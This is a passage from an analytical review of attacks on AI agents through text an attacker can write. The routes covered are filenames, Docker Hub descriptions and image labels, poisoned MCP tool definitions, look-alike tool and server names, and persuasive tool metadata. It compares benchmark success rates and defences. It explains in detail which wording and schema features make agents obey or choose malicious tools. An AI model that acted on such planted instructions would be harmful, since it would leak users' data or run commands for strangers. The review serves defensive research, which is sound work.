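The defences included new standing instructions for the model and a ban on some categories of website. Anthropic was also testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. The fall to zero is encouraging, because labels written by strangers are otherwise hard to defend against. But Anthropic gives neither separate rates for the four types nor the number of trials. A rate of 35.7% requires at least 14 trials, with five successful attacks. With only 14 trials, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, at 95% confidence. The figures also don't show which defence caused the fall.

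Anthropic later reported significant further progress for the extension. Its evaluation used an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work, which is a harder test than a fixed list of cases. But the evaluation measures resistance to prompt injection in general, so its results don't replace the earlier figures for addresses, titles and form fields.

### Filenames that a collaborator can write

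A coding assistant usually needs to know which files a project contains. Whoever prepared the folder chose the file names, whether that was a colleague or the author of a project the developer downloaded.

The security company Tenable tested two such assistants in 2025. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* covers version 0.28.0 of GitHub's assistant, running in the editor Visual Studio Code with Claude Sonnet 4. The application added a file's name to the user's prompt, and the model followed the instructions in the name. This did not happen on every attempt, which Tenable attributes to the randomness of language models or to other protections. *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) reports the same flaw in version 1.10.7 of Windsurf, a code editor with its own model, SWE-1.

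Windsurf's makers replied that a feature inherited from Visual Studio Code partly solves the problem. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, a dialog prompts them to say whether they trust whoever wrote its files. This is reasonable for code, which can do harm when it runs, but less helpful for filenames, because the developer answers once for the whole folder, often before looking through it, and few people would expect a filename to trigger actions on their behalf.

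The severity ratings for the Windsurf flaw show some uncertainty about who the attacker is. Tenable's *CVE-2025-36730* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists scores under several versions of the standard rating system. The score under one version is 3.5 out of 10 and assumes an attacker who already has high privileges, which suits a trusted member of a team. The score under a newer version is 4.6 and assumes an attacker with no privileges, which suits a stranger who publishes a project and waits for someone to open it. On 23 October 2025, nine days after the catalogue entry appeared, Cybersecurity Help's *Prompt Injection in Windsurf* (2025) still listed no patch.

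Public evidence on filenames is thin, consisting mainly of these two reports, each about one version of one product, and the passing mention by Nassi and colleagues. Tenable's tests show that a filename can reach a model as part of the user's prompt and that a model will sometimes follow instructions in it. The tests are too narrow to show how common the problem is or whether newer models still have it.

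### Descriptions and labels that a package publisher can write

Docker packages a program together with everything it needs to run. Publishers upload these packages, called images, to repositories on Docker Hub, a public catalogue, where each repository has a description. An image can also contain labels, which are short notes from its publisher, such as a version number. In 2025 Docker added an AI assistant, Ask Gordon, that could answer questions about images and repositories.

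In *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker*, a Pillar Security post, Eilon Cohen (2025) tested an attack that placed a brief pointer to an outside address in a repository's description. When the user asked the assistant, Ask Gordon, to describe the repository, it fetched the text at that address and followed the instructions there. It collected records of the user's software builds and sent them, along with the chat history, to the attacker's server without asking for approval at any stage.

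The user in this test had not installed anything. They had asked what a package was, as a careful person would before deciding whether to install it. Advice to be careful doesn't cover this case well, because asking about the package exposes the user.

Docker responded by requiring Ask Gordon to get the user's confirmation before it contacts an outside server or uses a sensitive tool. This change came in Docker Desktop 4.50.0, released on 6 November 2025. Docker did not issue a vulnerability catalogue number for the flaw because the assistant was still in beta, so incident counts based only on that catalogue will not include it.

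Cohen argues that a list of permitted websites would not have stopped the attack, because the planted text was on Docker Hub, which any such list would include. Cohen is right that the text would still have reached the model. But the demonstrated attack also required the assistant to fetch further instructions from an outside address and then send the data to one, and a strict list would have blocked both requests. An attacker might have found a way around the list, but the demonstration doesn't show one.

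A second company, Noma Security, found a similar attack that uses image labels and named it DockerDash. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack begins when a user asks the Ask Gordon assistant about an image and it reads all of the image's labels. The assistant turns an instruction in a label into a request to Docker's MCP Gateway, a program that passes requests from agents to MCP servers. The gateway calls the requested tool, which runs with the user's Docker permissions.

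The versions of the assistant all read the same kind of label in the same way, but the consequences depended on what each version allowed the assistant to do. According to SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft*, the attacker could run commands through the command-line and cloud versions. The desktop version could only read, so there the attacker could steal information such as the user's installed tools, Docker settings and network layout.

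Noma blames the gateway in part, because it can't distinguish an informational label from an authorised instruction. That may be too much to expect, since the gateway receives a well-formed request from the user's own assistant, and the request may not show that a label prompted it. The assistant is the last component to receive both the label and the user's question, and it processes both as text. Docker's remedy, in the same November release, blocks the route by which the data left and asks the user to confirm before any MCP tool runs, so it doesn't depend on distinguishing labels from instructions. As with Cursor's dialogs for poisoned tool descriptions, how much the confirmation helps depends on whether the user can see what the call will do.

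Docker later fixed a flaw in which a label could do harm without involving a model. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes a plugin that built a system command from an image's label without properly checking it. A malicious image could therefore run code with full control of the machine if the user referred to it. Programmers have for decades reliably prevented such flaws by specifying which characters and forms a field may contain and rejecting everything else. This method would not have protected Ask Gordon, because an instruction in plain English can be a valid label.

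## Benchmarks of how often models obey poisoned tool definitions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the first large benchmark for poisoned tool definitions, appeared in August 2025, four months after Invariant Labs described tool poisoning. It tests many models on the same 1,348 cases, built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and measures how often the attack works. Each case combines an ordinary user request with one extra tool whose description contains a hidden instruction.

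The instruction always called for an action that one of the server's genuine tools could perform, such as reading a private key or sending an email to a different address. As in Invariant's shadowing test, the poisoned tool never had to run. Wang and colleagues chose this design because a call to a trusted tool looks less suspicious, and because a host is more likely to restrict a new tool than an established one. They drafted the cases with GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, then removed by hand any attacks that the server's tools couldn't carry out.

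For each case, the researchers put all the tool definitions in the system prompt, added the user's request, and recorded the model's tool calls. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the hidden instruction. Malformed replies counted as neither successes nor failures.

The benchmark covered 16 models. Four of these, different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes 20 settings. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one value in a call the user had asked for succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average. That seems plausible, since the model is making the right call with only one detail wrong.

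The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the instruction. In another 18.9% of the failures, it tried to call the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure because the attack was supposed to leave that tool unused, but some of these calls could still have leaked data through their arguments.

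### Moving attack text between tool output and descriptions

Wang and colleagues also took attack texts from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool output, and put them in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, these texts worked 0.1% of the time with reasoning and never without it, while texts written for tool descriptions worked 41.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.0% without it.

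They suggest that a tool's output is the newest text in the context when the model reads it, while a description is one of many that have been there from the start. The borrowed texts were also bare commands that didn't specify when they applied. Because a description is present during every request, a model can easily overlook a command that has no stated condition.

This test used only one small model. Invariant Labs suspected the opposite, that tool output is less prominent than tool descriptions, after its tool-description text at first failed as a WhatsApp message. In both tests, the wording of the text may have mattered more than its location.

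*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. It ran ten models on 2,000 cases with working tools and checked afterwards whether the attack had changed anything in the agent's workspace. It used the same six harmful tasks, such as ending a running process, in several places. One version put the task in a tool's description, and others put it in a tool's response that posed as either a user message or an error message.

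GPT-5 carried out the task in 48.9% of cases when the task was in the tool description, but in only 0.3% when it was in the fake user message and 1.3% when it was in the fake error. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, at 2.6% for the description, 91.8% for the fake user message and 64.9% for the fake error. The comparison isn't perfectly matched either, because the responses contained a persuasive lead-in that the descriptions lacked. But that lead-in should have made the responses more effective, and they still rarely worked on GPT-5.

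One explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to distrust tool output, the usual channel for indirect prompt injection, and that this training didn't extend to tool definitions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a good score on tests with poisoned web pages and emails is weak evidence that a model will resist poisoned tool definitions.

### Checking whether the attack did anything

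Wang and colleagues counted the calls a model produced but did not check their effects. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) executed the calls in *When the Manual Lies*. Their benchmark, MCP-TDP, has 32 cases covering harms such as unwanted commands, leaked information and deleted files. They ran each case in a fresh isolated container and repeated it five times per model. They used scripts to check for traces such as a new file or a server log entry, and a person confirmed the result.

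The paper appeared in May 2026 but covers eight models from 2025 or earlier. The average attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3-32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents also completed the user's own request at least 91.8% of the time on average, so most victims would have had little reason to look further.

Attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time when the attacker offered a new tool and 95.2% of the time when the attacker altered the description of a tool the agent already had. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to something like trust in familiar tools. If they are right, a rug pull would be more dangerous than a malicious tool presented as new.

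But the evidence for this is thin. The two kinds of attack also differed in wording, since the new tools described the extra step as a requirement and the altered ones described it as routine maintenance. The samples look small too, because the rate for new tools is a multiple of 1/16 for seven of the eight models. This suggests 16 results per model, so a gap of 12.4 points would be about two cases. Several models have a rate of 99.8% for altered tools, which can't be a simple share of 160 runs or fewer. It seems safest to conclude that these attacks worked on these models most of the time, without relying on the exact rates.

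### The same model in different tests

A comparison of individual models shows that much of the gap between the 36.5% average in the first of these benchmarks and the rates near 100% in MCP-TDP comes from the tests themselves rather than from agents getting worse. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) tested four older OpenAI models on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, and counted an attack as successful only if the logs linked the poisoned text to an actual leak or unauthorised action. Tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of 860 runs.

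| Model | MCPTox | MSB, descriptions only | MCP-TDP | MCP Pitfall Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | – | 99.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 2.6% | – | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | – | 89.3% | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | 66.9% | 89.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | – | 90.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 52.5% | – | – |

The measured rate at which GPT-4o-mini obeys poisoned tool definitions ranges from 2.6% to 61.8%, depending on who wrote the attack and how they counted successes. Stricter counting can't be the main reason some rates are lower, because Liu and colleagues checked for real effects and still got the highest rates. The tests also differ in their attack texts, the number of steps each attack needs and the surrounding tools. A figure like "GPT-4o obeys poisoned descriptions 99.7% of the time" therefore means little without the name of the test. It is useful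 to compare models only within one test, preferably one that covers many models.

### Twelve frameworks and eighteen models

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the most comprehensive test so far in July 2026 and published the results that November. They tested every combination of 45 attack scenarios, 18 models and 12 ways of connecting a model to its tools (eleven agent frameworks and, as a baseline, OpenAI's plain API), for a total of 9,720 trials.

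Each trial connected the agent to two servers. An ordinary server provided five tools for handling files and making web requests, and a malicious one provided the poisoned definitions. The agent also had access to a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers gave it a harmless task and monitored a collecting server, which stood in for the attacker's machine and logged every request. Errors ended 237 trials, and another 268 didn't run, mostly because four of the frameworks couldn't use GPT-5.5. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 trials, or 22.9%.

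The framework made little difference to the overall rate, which was between 23.4% and 26.1% for eight frameworks and the plain interface. If all nine had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 91% of the time. Shaikh and Montaruli treat this calculation as descriptive only, because every framework faced the same models and scenarios and the trials were not independent. They also read the frameworks' code and found no deliberate check on descriptions in any of them.

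Three frameworks differed for other reasons. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, largely because it rejects duplicate tool names. Smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code with explanatory comments, and Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that safety training on ordinary tool definitions carries over poorly to that format.

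The set-ups differed more for individual models than they did on average. The gap between the best and worst of the nine similar set-ups was about 10 points for a typical model and 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. A developer who has already chosen a model might therefore improve safety by changing the framework, even though none of the nine was clearly safer overall.

The differences between models were much larger:

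| Provider | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Fable 5: 0.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS-120B: 38.1%; GPT-5.5: 12.4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Mistral Large 3: 43.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1: 3.6%; DeepSeek-V3.2: 44.0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
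| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

These differences are too large and too stable to be noise. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by 0.1 points and 93.5% of the trials had the same outcome. They also read 1,259 transcripts to check the automatic scoring.

Refusals were rare in 2025 but had become common in the best models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 valid trials and cited the poisoned description as its reason. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in ten trials, and in four of those it described the text as a prompt injection but still made the attacker's call. A monitor that looked only for a warning in the model's reply would have wrongly classified those four trials as safe.

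Some of the low rates may not reflect resistance to poisoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6% here after 70.9% and 90.0% in the earlier benchmarks, and it would be odd if the same model had become so much more resistant. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models did their tasks without poisoning, so they can't distinguish a model that resists from one that handles its tools badly. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to have a rate of only 3.2% in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, but a spending limit had cut its runs short.

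In some of Fable 5's trials, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced anything, and Shaikh and Montaruli excluded these trials as errors. Counting them as failed attacks seems natural, since nothing leaked, and keeps the rate at 0.4%.

### What a success amounts to

The overall rate of 22.9% from Shaikh and Montaruli includes trials in which nothing reached the attacker. Here it is beside two stricter definitions, all as shares of the 9,215 valid trials:

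- The agent made a call the attacker wanted: 2,113 / 9,215 = 22.9%
- The collecting server logged a request: 742 / 9,215 = 8.1%
- The collecting server received the secret: 255 / 9,215 = 2.8%

The design of the experiment kept the lower figures down, so they don't show that the first one exaggerates the danger. In 1,067 of the trials that count only under the broadest definition, the agent called a tool on the malicious server and included the attacker's address. That server's tools were stubs, which record a call and return a prepared reply without sending anything. Only the ordinary server's two web tools could reach the collecting server, so it could not have logged these trials, however completely the agent obeyed.

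A real attacker could keep any data sent in the arguments, as with Invariant's addition tool. If the 1,067 stub calls count as contact with the attacker, the middle figure rises from 742 trials to 1,809 (19.6%).

This is probably closer to how often the agent would have reached the attacker. It doesn't measure how often the agent would also have sent the secret, because a call can contain the attacker's address and nothing else of value. So 2.8% is a lower limit on the rate of theft, and the data don't give a precise upper limit.

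Most of the other trials in the gap were less serious. In 290, the agent opened the planted file but made no network request, and in 14 it used a tool that the scenario had told it not to use. Someone worried about stolen passwords could reasonably ignore these trials, but they are relevant to whether a stranger's text can direct an agent.

### Which parts of a definition worked

Shaikh and Montaruli put the attack in the tool description in 26 of their 45 scenarios, and the main class of description attacks succeeded in 27.2% of 5,359 trials. Attacks involving annotations succeeded almost as often, at 24.3%. Parameter binding, which targets the values that a model puts into a call, had the highest success rate, at 51.9%. Text hidden in the description with invisible characters never worked in 209 trials.

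The ranking is tentative because the figures for parameter binding, annotations and invisible characters each come from a single attack text. Each has just over 200 valid trials, and one scenario produces at most 216, one for each combination of model and framework. A better or worse text could have changed their order. The zero for invisible characters is encouraging, because users who read the descriptions would not see such text, but another way of hiding it might work.

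Other class names overstate what the researchers tested. In four scenarios, the description claimed to involve a special feature, such as a live stream of results or a notification from the server, but the researchers didn't use the feature itself. Those results show how models respond to a claim about the feature, but not whether text arriving through it would work.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that models mostly don't act on instructions in structured fields. But their breakdown has no separate figure for parameter descriptions or undeclared fields, the parts of the schema that CyberArk tested, so it can't show whether the undeclared field that worked in Cursor in 2025 would still work on a 2026 model.

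Zhang and colleagues did test one part of the schema. They added a parameter for information from outside the task, which the tool didn't need, as Pearcy had done in Claude Desktop. The models supplied the information in 76.5% of cases on average, more than for any other attack in the benchmark, and GPT-5 did so in 98.8%. The harm is hard to judge, because one of the items requested was just the name of the model in use, which a model has little reason to protect. But the result suggests that Pearcy's attack can work outside Claude Desktop.

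### Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Liu and colleagues call this the "Paradox of Capability", and Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern. *Weighing the Envelope*, a paper on defences from November 2026, repeats the claim. If it were true in general, every improvement in models would make poisoned definitions more dangerous.

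There is a sensible idea behind it. For an attack to succeed, the model must try to follow the hidden instruction and must also manage to carry it out:

P(success) = P(tries) × P(manages, given that it tries)

Greater ability raises the second factor. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that attacks on Qwen3-32B sometimes failed because the model couldn't complete the steps. But the first factor depends on what the model has learned to do with such instructions, and a developer can reduce it through training. We can't determine from the formula alone which effect is stronger.

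The 2025 evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable is mixed, even in the papers that make this claim. Wang and colleagues support it with Qwen3, whose 32-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) With reasoning on, their full results were 41.8% for the 8-billion version, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion, so vulnerability did not rise steadily with size. They also describe Phi-4 as one of the more powerful models, although Microsoft designed it to be small, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far less vulnerable than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

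The evidence is stronger for reasoning. Turning it on raised the average for the four Qwen3 models from 15.0% to 44.5%, and differences in training can't explain the increase because each model was compared with itself. A model that works through its context step by step may give more attention to every sentence in a description, including the attacker's.

Zhang and colleagues provide the best support for the claim. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 obeyed instructions in tool descriptions 49% to 67% of the time, while the Llama and Qwen3 models and GPT-4o-mini did so at most 5% of the time. Across all twelve attack types, models that completed more of the users' tasks also had higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.8.

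That correlation is partly built in, because a model that rarely makes a proper tool call will score low on both measures. For instructions in descriptions alone, the correlation with task completion drops to about 0.3, which could easily be chance with only ten models. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fewer tasks than any other model but was still among those that most often obeyed instructions in descriptions.

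In Shaikh and Montaruli's results, a model's capability no longer predicts much about how often it obeys poisoned tool definitions. Anthropic's newest models all obeyed less than 2% of the time, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, from the previous generation, obeyed 12.5% and 14.5% of the time. By contrast, Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, obeyed more often than the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 and twice as often as its predecessor, Mistral Large 2.

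Other tests from 2026 also show no consistent relationship between a model's size and how often it obeys poisoned tool definitions. *INFUSE* reported rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. In Birhan and colleagues' benchmark, two models with 3 billion parameters had rates between those of Claude Opus 4.7 (44.3%) and Grok 4.3 (81.6%).

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with newer models on tools that web pages offer to an agent. For attacks that relied on the wording of a tool's description, the average success rate was 13 to 18 points lower against the newer models in some conditions and unchanged in others. Attacks that relied only on the presence of a malicious tool still worked nearly every time.

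On this evidence the general claim is wrong. A more limited version may be right: an attack needs a model with some ability, so very weak models can look safe, and in 2025 several leading models had that ability without much training against this kind of attack. Shaikh and Montaruli think the provider's investment in safety training is now the main predictor, but they infer that investment from the pattern of results and acknowledge that other differences between models could contribute. They still write that better instruction-following may make models more susceptible, which is possible if a model's training improves nothing else.

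### Attacks that the models may have seen before

Training data may also explain the low rates for Anthropic's models. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, so a newer model may have been trained on similar texts. It might recognise the known attacks and still obey a new one.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated their test cases with a stock phrase from older prompt injections placed before the hidden instruction. This made little difference for most models. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two phrases they tried reduced the success rate from 47.7% to 6.4% for attacks that changed a value in a tool call. The phrase made the request look more like a familiar attack without changing how harmful it was, which suggests that the model was reacting at least partly to the style.

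Exposure to published attacks can't fully explain why Anthropic's models resist them. Every company has access to these attacks, yet Mistral's newer large model did worse than its older one. Including an attack in the training data doesn't by itself teach a model to resist it, so Anthropic must have done something more. It is unclear how far the resistance extends beyond the known examples.

New attacks would be a better test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They put their attacks in tool results, files and web pages. To succeed, an attack had to cause the harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep it out of the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored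 higher on a hard science exam tended to be less vulnerable, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Vulnerability depended more on model family, which agrees with Shaikh and Montaruli.

Anthropic's models also did well against attacks that people had written for the competition. But when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks on other models, none of those that had beaten the vulnerable Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. A benchmark of attacks that work on average models can therefore give a strong model a score near zero even though effective attacks on it exist.

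Shaikh and Montaruli ran each scenario once per combination of model and framework, but an attacker can try again with different text. In a general prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, which allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against the newer Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The rates are low and falling, but the test didn't use tool definitions, so they don't establish how Fable 5 would respond to a poisoned definition unlike any it had seen.

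## Experiments on names, look-alikes and persuasive wording

The best recent models often notice the commands in poisoned tool descriptions and refuse to follow them. But an attacker who only wants an agent to pick the wrong tool may not need a command. The agent chooses tools by reading their names, descriptions and schemas, so the attacker can get a tool called by making it resemble the right one or sound better.

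Suppose a user has connected a weather server that offers `get_forecast`, and later adds a second server whose owner has copied that definition to collect travel plans. A filter that searches definitions for instructions would find nothing in the copy, because it contains only the original's ordinary statements about weather. The copy is dangerous because of who runs the server, which can't be seen in the text. Unlike Kosman's parameter named after a private key, the copy would look innocent even to a careful reader.

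Researchers have tested squatting, which means giving a tool or server a name that passes for a trusted one. They have also tested persuasive wording meant to make an agent prefer one tool over others that would do the job as well or better.

### Look-alike servers and tools in COPEX

COPEX, the October 2026 benchmark from Birhan and colleagues, includes both kinds of squatting among its 25 attack types. The researchers changed only the model, keeping the agent's program, standing instructions and ten-turn limit fixed. They tested nine models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to two 3-billion-parameter models running on a workstation. Each attack type accounted for 135 of the 3,375 trials.

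| COPEX's name for the attack | What happened in it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Server-name squatting | A look-alike server posed as legitimate infrastructure | 94.8% |
| Tool-name squatting | A look-alike tool posed as a legitimate one | 58.5% |
| Function dependency injection | A description demanded needless calls to other tools first | 51.9% |
| Parameter poisoning | A description redirected or changed the user's values | 43.0% |
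| Tool poisoning | Fabricated validation results got past a security check | 26.7% |
| Tool shadowing | A malicious server registered tools that "shadow" legitimate ones | 0.7% |

Two of these names can mislead anyone comparing studies. "Tool poisoning" here means fabricated validation results rather than hidden instructions, so the 26.7% isn't comparable to the 36.5% average in MCPTox or to any other paper's "tool poisoning" figure. Invariant Labs used "tool shadowing" for a description that changed the recipient in another server's email tool, which is closer to what COPEX calls parameter poisoning. The single success in 135 shadowing trials is therefore not evidence that Invariant's attack has stopped working.

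Server-name squatting succeeded in every trial on seven of the nine models. One of the seven was Opus 4.7, which had the lowest overall attack success rate in the benchmark and resisted every direct and indirect prompt injection. Its defenses against planted commands apparently don't protect it from plausible server names.

The figure for tool names is odder. Eight of the nine models scored exactly 60%, and the ninth scored 46.7%. With five scenarios and three runs of each, a model scores 60% if three scenarios always work and two never do. It would be a strange coincidence if GPT-5.5 and a 3-billion-parameter model were equally susceptible, so the rate probably depends more on the scenarios than on the models, and five different scenarios could have given 20% or 100%.

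The scoring method also affects the results. In a smaller test on four models, Birhan and colleagues scored both squatting attacks in two ways. A program that checked the logs for specific events scored tool-name squatting at 60% and server-name squatting at 95%. A language model that judged the whole outcome, including whether the agent trusted the look-alike's output, scored them at 100% and 80%. Because the order reversed, I wouldn't rely on the main table to decide which kind of squatting works better.

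In the main benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the trials for 15 of the 25 attack types. GPT-5.5 then judged the same trials, and the two models agreed on 84.2% of them. For Llama 3.2, the success rate on those trials was 74.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge and 50.5% with GPT-5.5.

Scanning the definitions with a guard model didn't reduce the success of either squatting attack, which makes sense if the definitions contain nothing suspicious. But COPEX's results tables have no control that separates the effect of the name from that of the look-alike's other features.

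### Which parts of a definition a look-alike needs

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) ran those controls in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*. An honest server offered a tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and an attacker's server offered one competing tool. The competing tool's name was either identical to the honest tool's or unrelated to it. Its description was unrelated, copied, or reworded to add claims of official approval and security. Its schema either accepted the inputs the task needed or didn't. They ran each of the twelve combinations 50 times on each of five models.

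These are the shares of trials in which the model called the attacker's tool, for five of the combinations:

| What the attacker's tool had | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same name, suitable schema | 12% | 40% | 28% | 60% | 0% |
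| Same name and description, suitable schema | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 6% |
| Unrelated name, claims of approval, suitable schema | 4% | 20% | 50% | 42% | 0% |

A familiar name alone had almost no effect. Adding a suitable schema to a copied name and description raised the average from 0% to 78%, presumably because the models' choice depends partly on whether a tool can take the inputs in the request. The schema therefore affected which call the model made, in addition to its usual role as instructions for making a call.

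Copying can't explain why three models picked the attacker's version in all 50 trials. If two definitions are the same in every field that matters, a model with no other preference should pick each about half the time. Something else must have decided the choice, perhaps the order of the tools or the way the client handled two tools with the same name. The result therefore shows that these models went ahead despite the ambiguity, but it doesn't measure how convincing the copy was.

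Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, asked the user what to do in 94% of trials with the full copy. Anbiaee and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack, but they treat it as a sign that the client had failed to tie the request to a provider. I think that is a little harsh on the model, because half of the test prompts used ordinary wording, with no emphasis on a trusted destination or provider, and asking is sensible when two tools look the same. However, asking only helps if the host shows the user which server is which.

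In the last row of the table, the attacker's tool had a name unrelated to the task and still received up to half the calls, so a rule against duplicate names would not have stopped it. When the researchers repeated that test with five other unrelated names, the tool received an average of 69.6% of calls from DeepSeek V3 and 24.8% from GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's rate was zero with one name and substantial with another.

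### Persuasion in the 2025 experiments

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to advertising than to impersonation. The researchers gave a model two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They used 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with the tools listed in both orders, so that a preference for the first tool wouldn't distort the result.

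Adding one sentence that praised the tool and urged the model to use it whenever possible gave the edited copy more than seven times as many correct calls as the original, both with GPT-4.1 and with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Combining several edits raised the ratio to about 12 for GPT-4.1 and 11 for Qwen. Every edit that the researchers kept for a wider test on ten models had some advantage over the original, on average across the models.

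That sentence mixes a boast with a request. A filter for instructions might catch the request but leave the boast, which was more effective when Faghih and colleagues tested the two separately. The request alone gave ratios of 3.0 for GPT-4.1 and 2.0 for Qwen, while a boast alone gave 4.4 and 3.2.

The effect of some edits depended heavily on the model. With a claim that it was actively maintained, a tool received more than four times as many calls as the original on GPT-4.1, but less than twice as many on Qwen. Mentioning a famous technology company helped somewhat on GPT-4.1 and hardly at all on Qwen.

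Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, used the same weakness to steal data. They had a language model write the name, description and schema of a malicious tool so that agents would prefer it to the genuine ones. They gave each agent made-up personal details and standing instructions not to disclose them. The tests covered four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o-mini) and ten scenarios, including IT operations and investment management.

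When the attacker knew the agent's field and which tools it had, the agents called the malicious tool 81% to 95% of the time, the paper's headline range, and usually handed over the details when they did. Without that knowledge, the range was 23% to 83%, with GPT-4o-mini at the bottom. The elaborate method for improving the metadata was only partly responsible for the high rates, because simply asking a model for attractive metadata already produced rates of 72% to 90% when the attacker knew the field.

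Mo and colleagues also tried telling the agents to reject tools whose metadata or behaviour looked adversarial. This lowered the attack success rate by less than seven points on every model when the attacker knew the agent's field. It helped more, by 6 to 22 points, when the attacker didn't. I suspect this is because a tool written for the agent's field looks like one the agent should have.

When an agent uses tool search, an attacker's tool must first reach the shortlist, and then the model must choose it. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) planted one tool in each of two libraries, the larger with 9,650 genuine tools. They tested eight models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on seven tasks per library, with 100 phrasings of each task. The models chose the planted tool for 70% to 100% of requests, depending on the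 model, library and version of the attack.

In the same study, five older attacks that relied on explicit commands worked on GPT-4o only 0.4% to 32% of the time. Shi and colleagues explain that the search rarely returned them. A question about the weather resembles a description of a weather tool more than it resembles a command to choose a certain tool. An attacker whose tool must be found by search therefore has a reason to write relevant prose. Their own attack doesn't cleanly test prose without commands, because they call it prompt injection and write a separate part of the description to make the model choose the tool.

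### Praise and parameter names in 2026

Most of the models in those studies are now old, and many of the edits changed several things at once. Two later papers used newer models and better isolated the effect of each change.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested whether praise that contains no information affects which tool a model chooses. The four kinds of praise were superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promises of happy users. A script checked that no phrase contained a number, a unit or a word about what the tool could do. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data, then had two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between pairs of tools.

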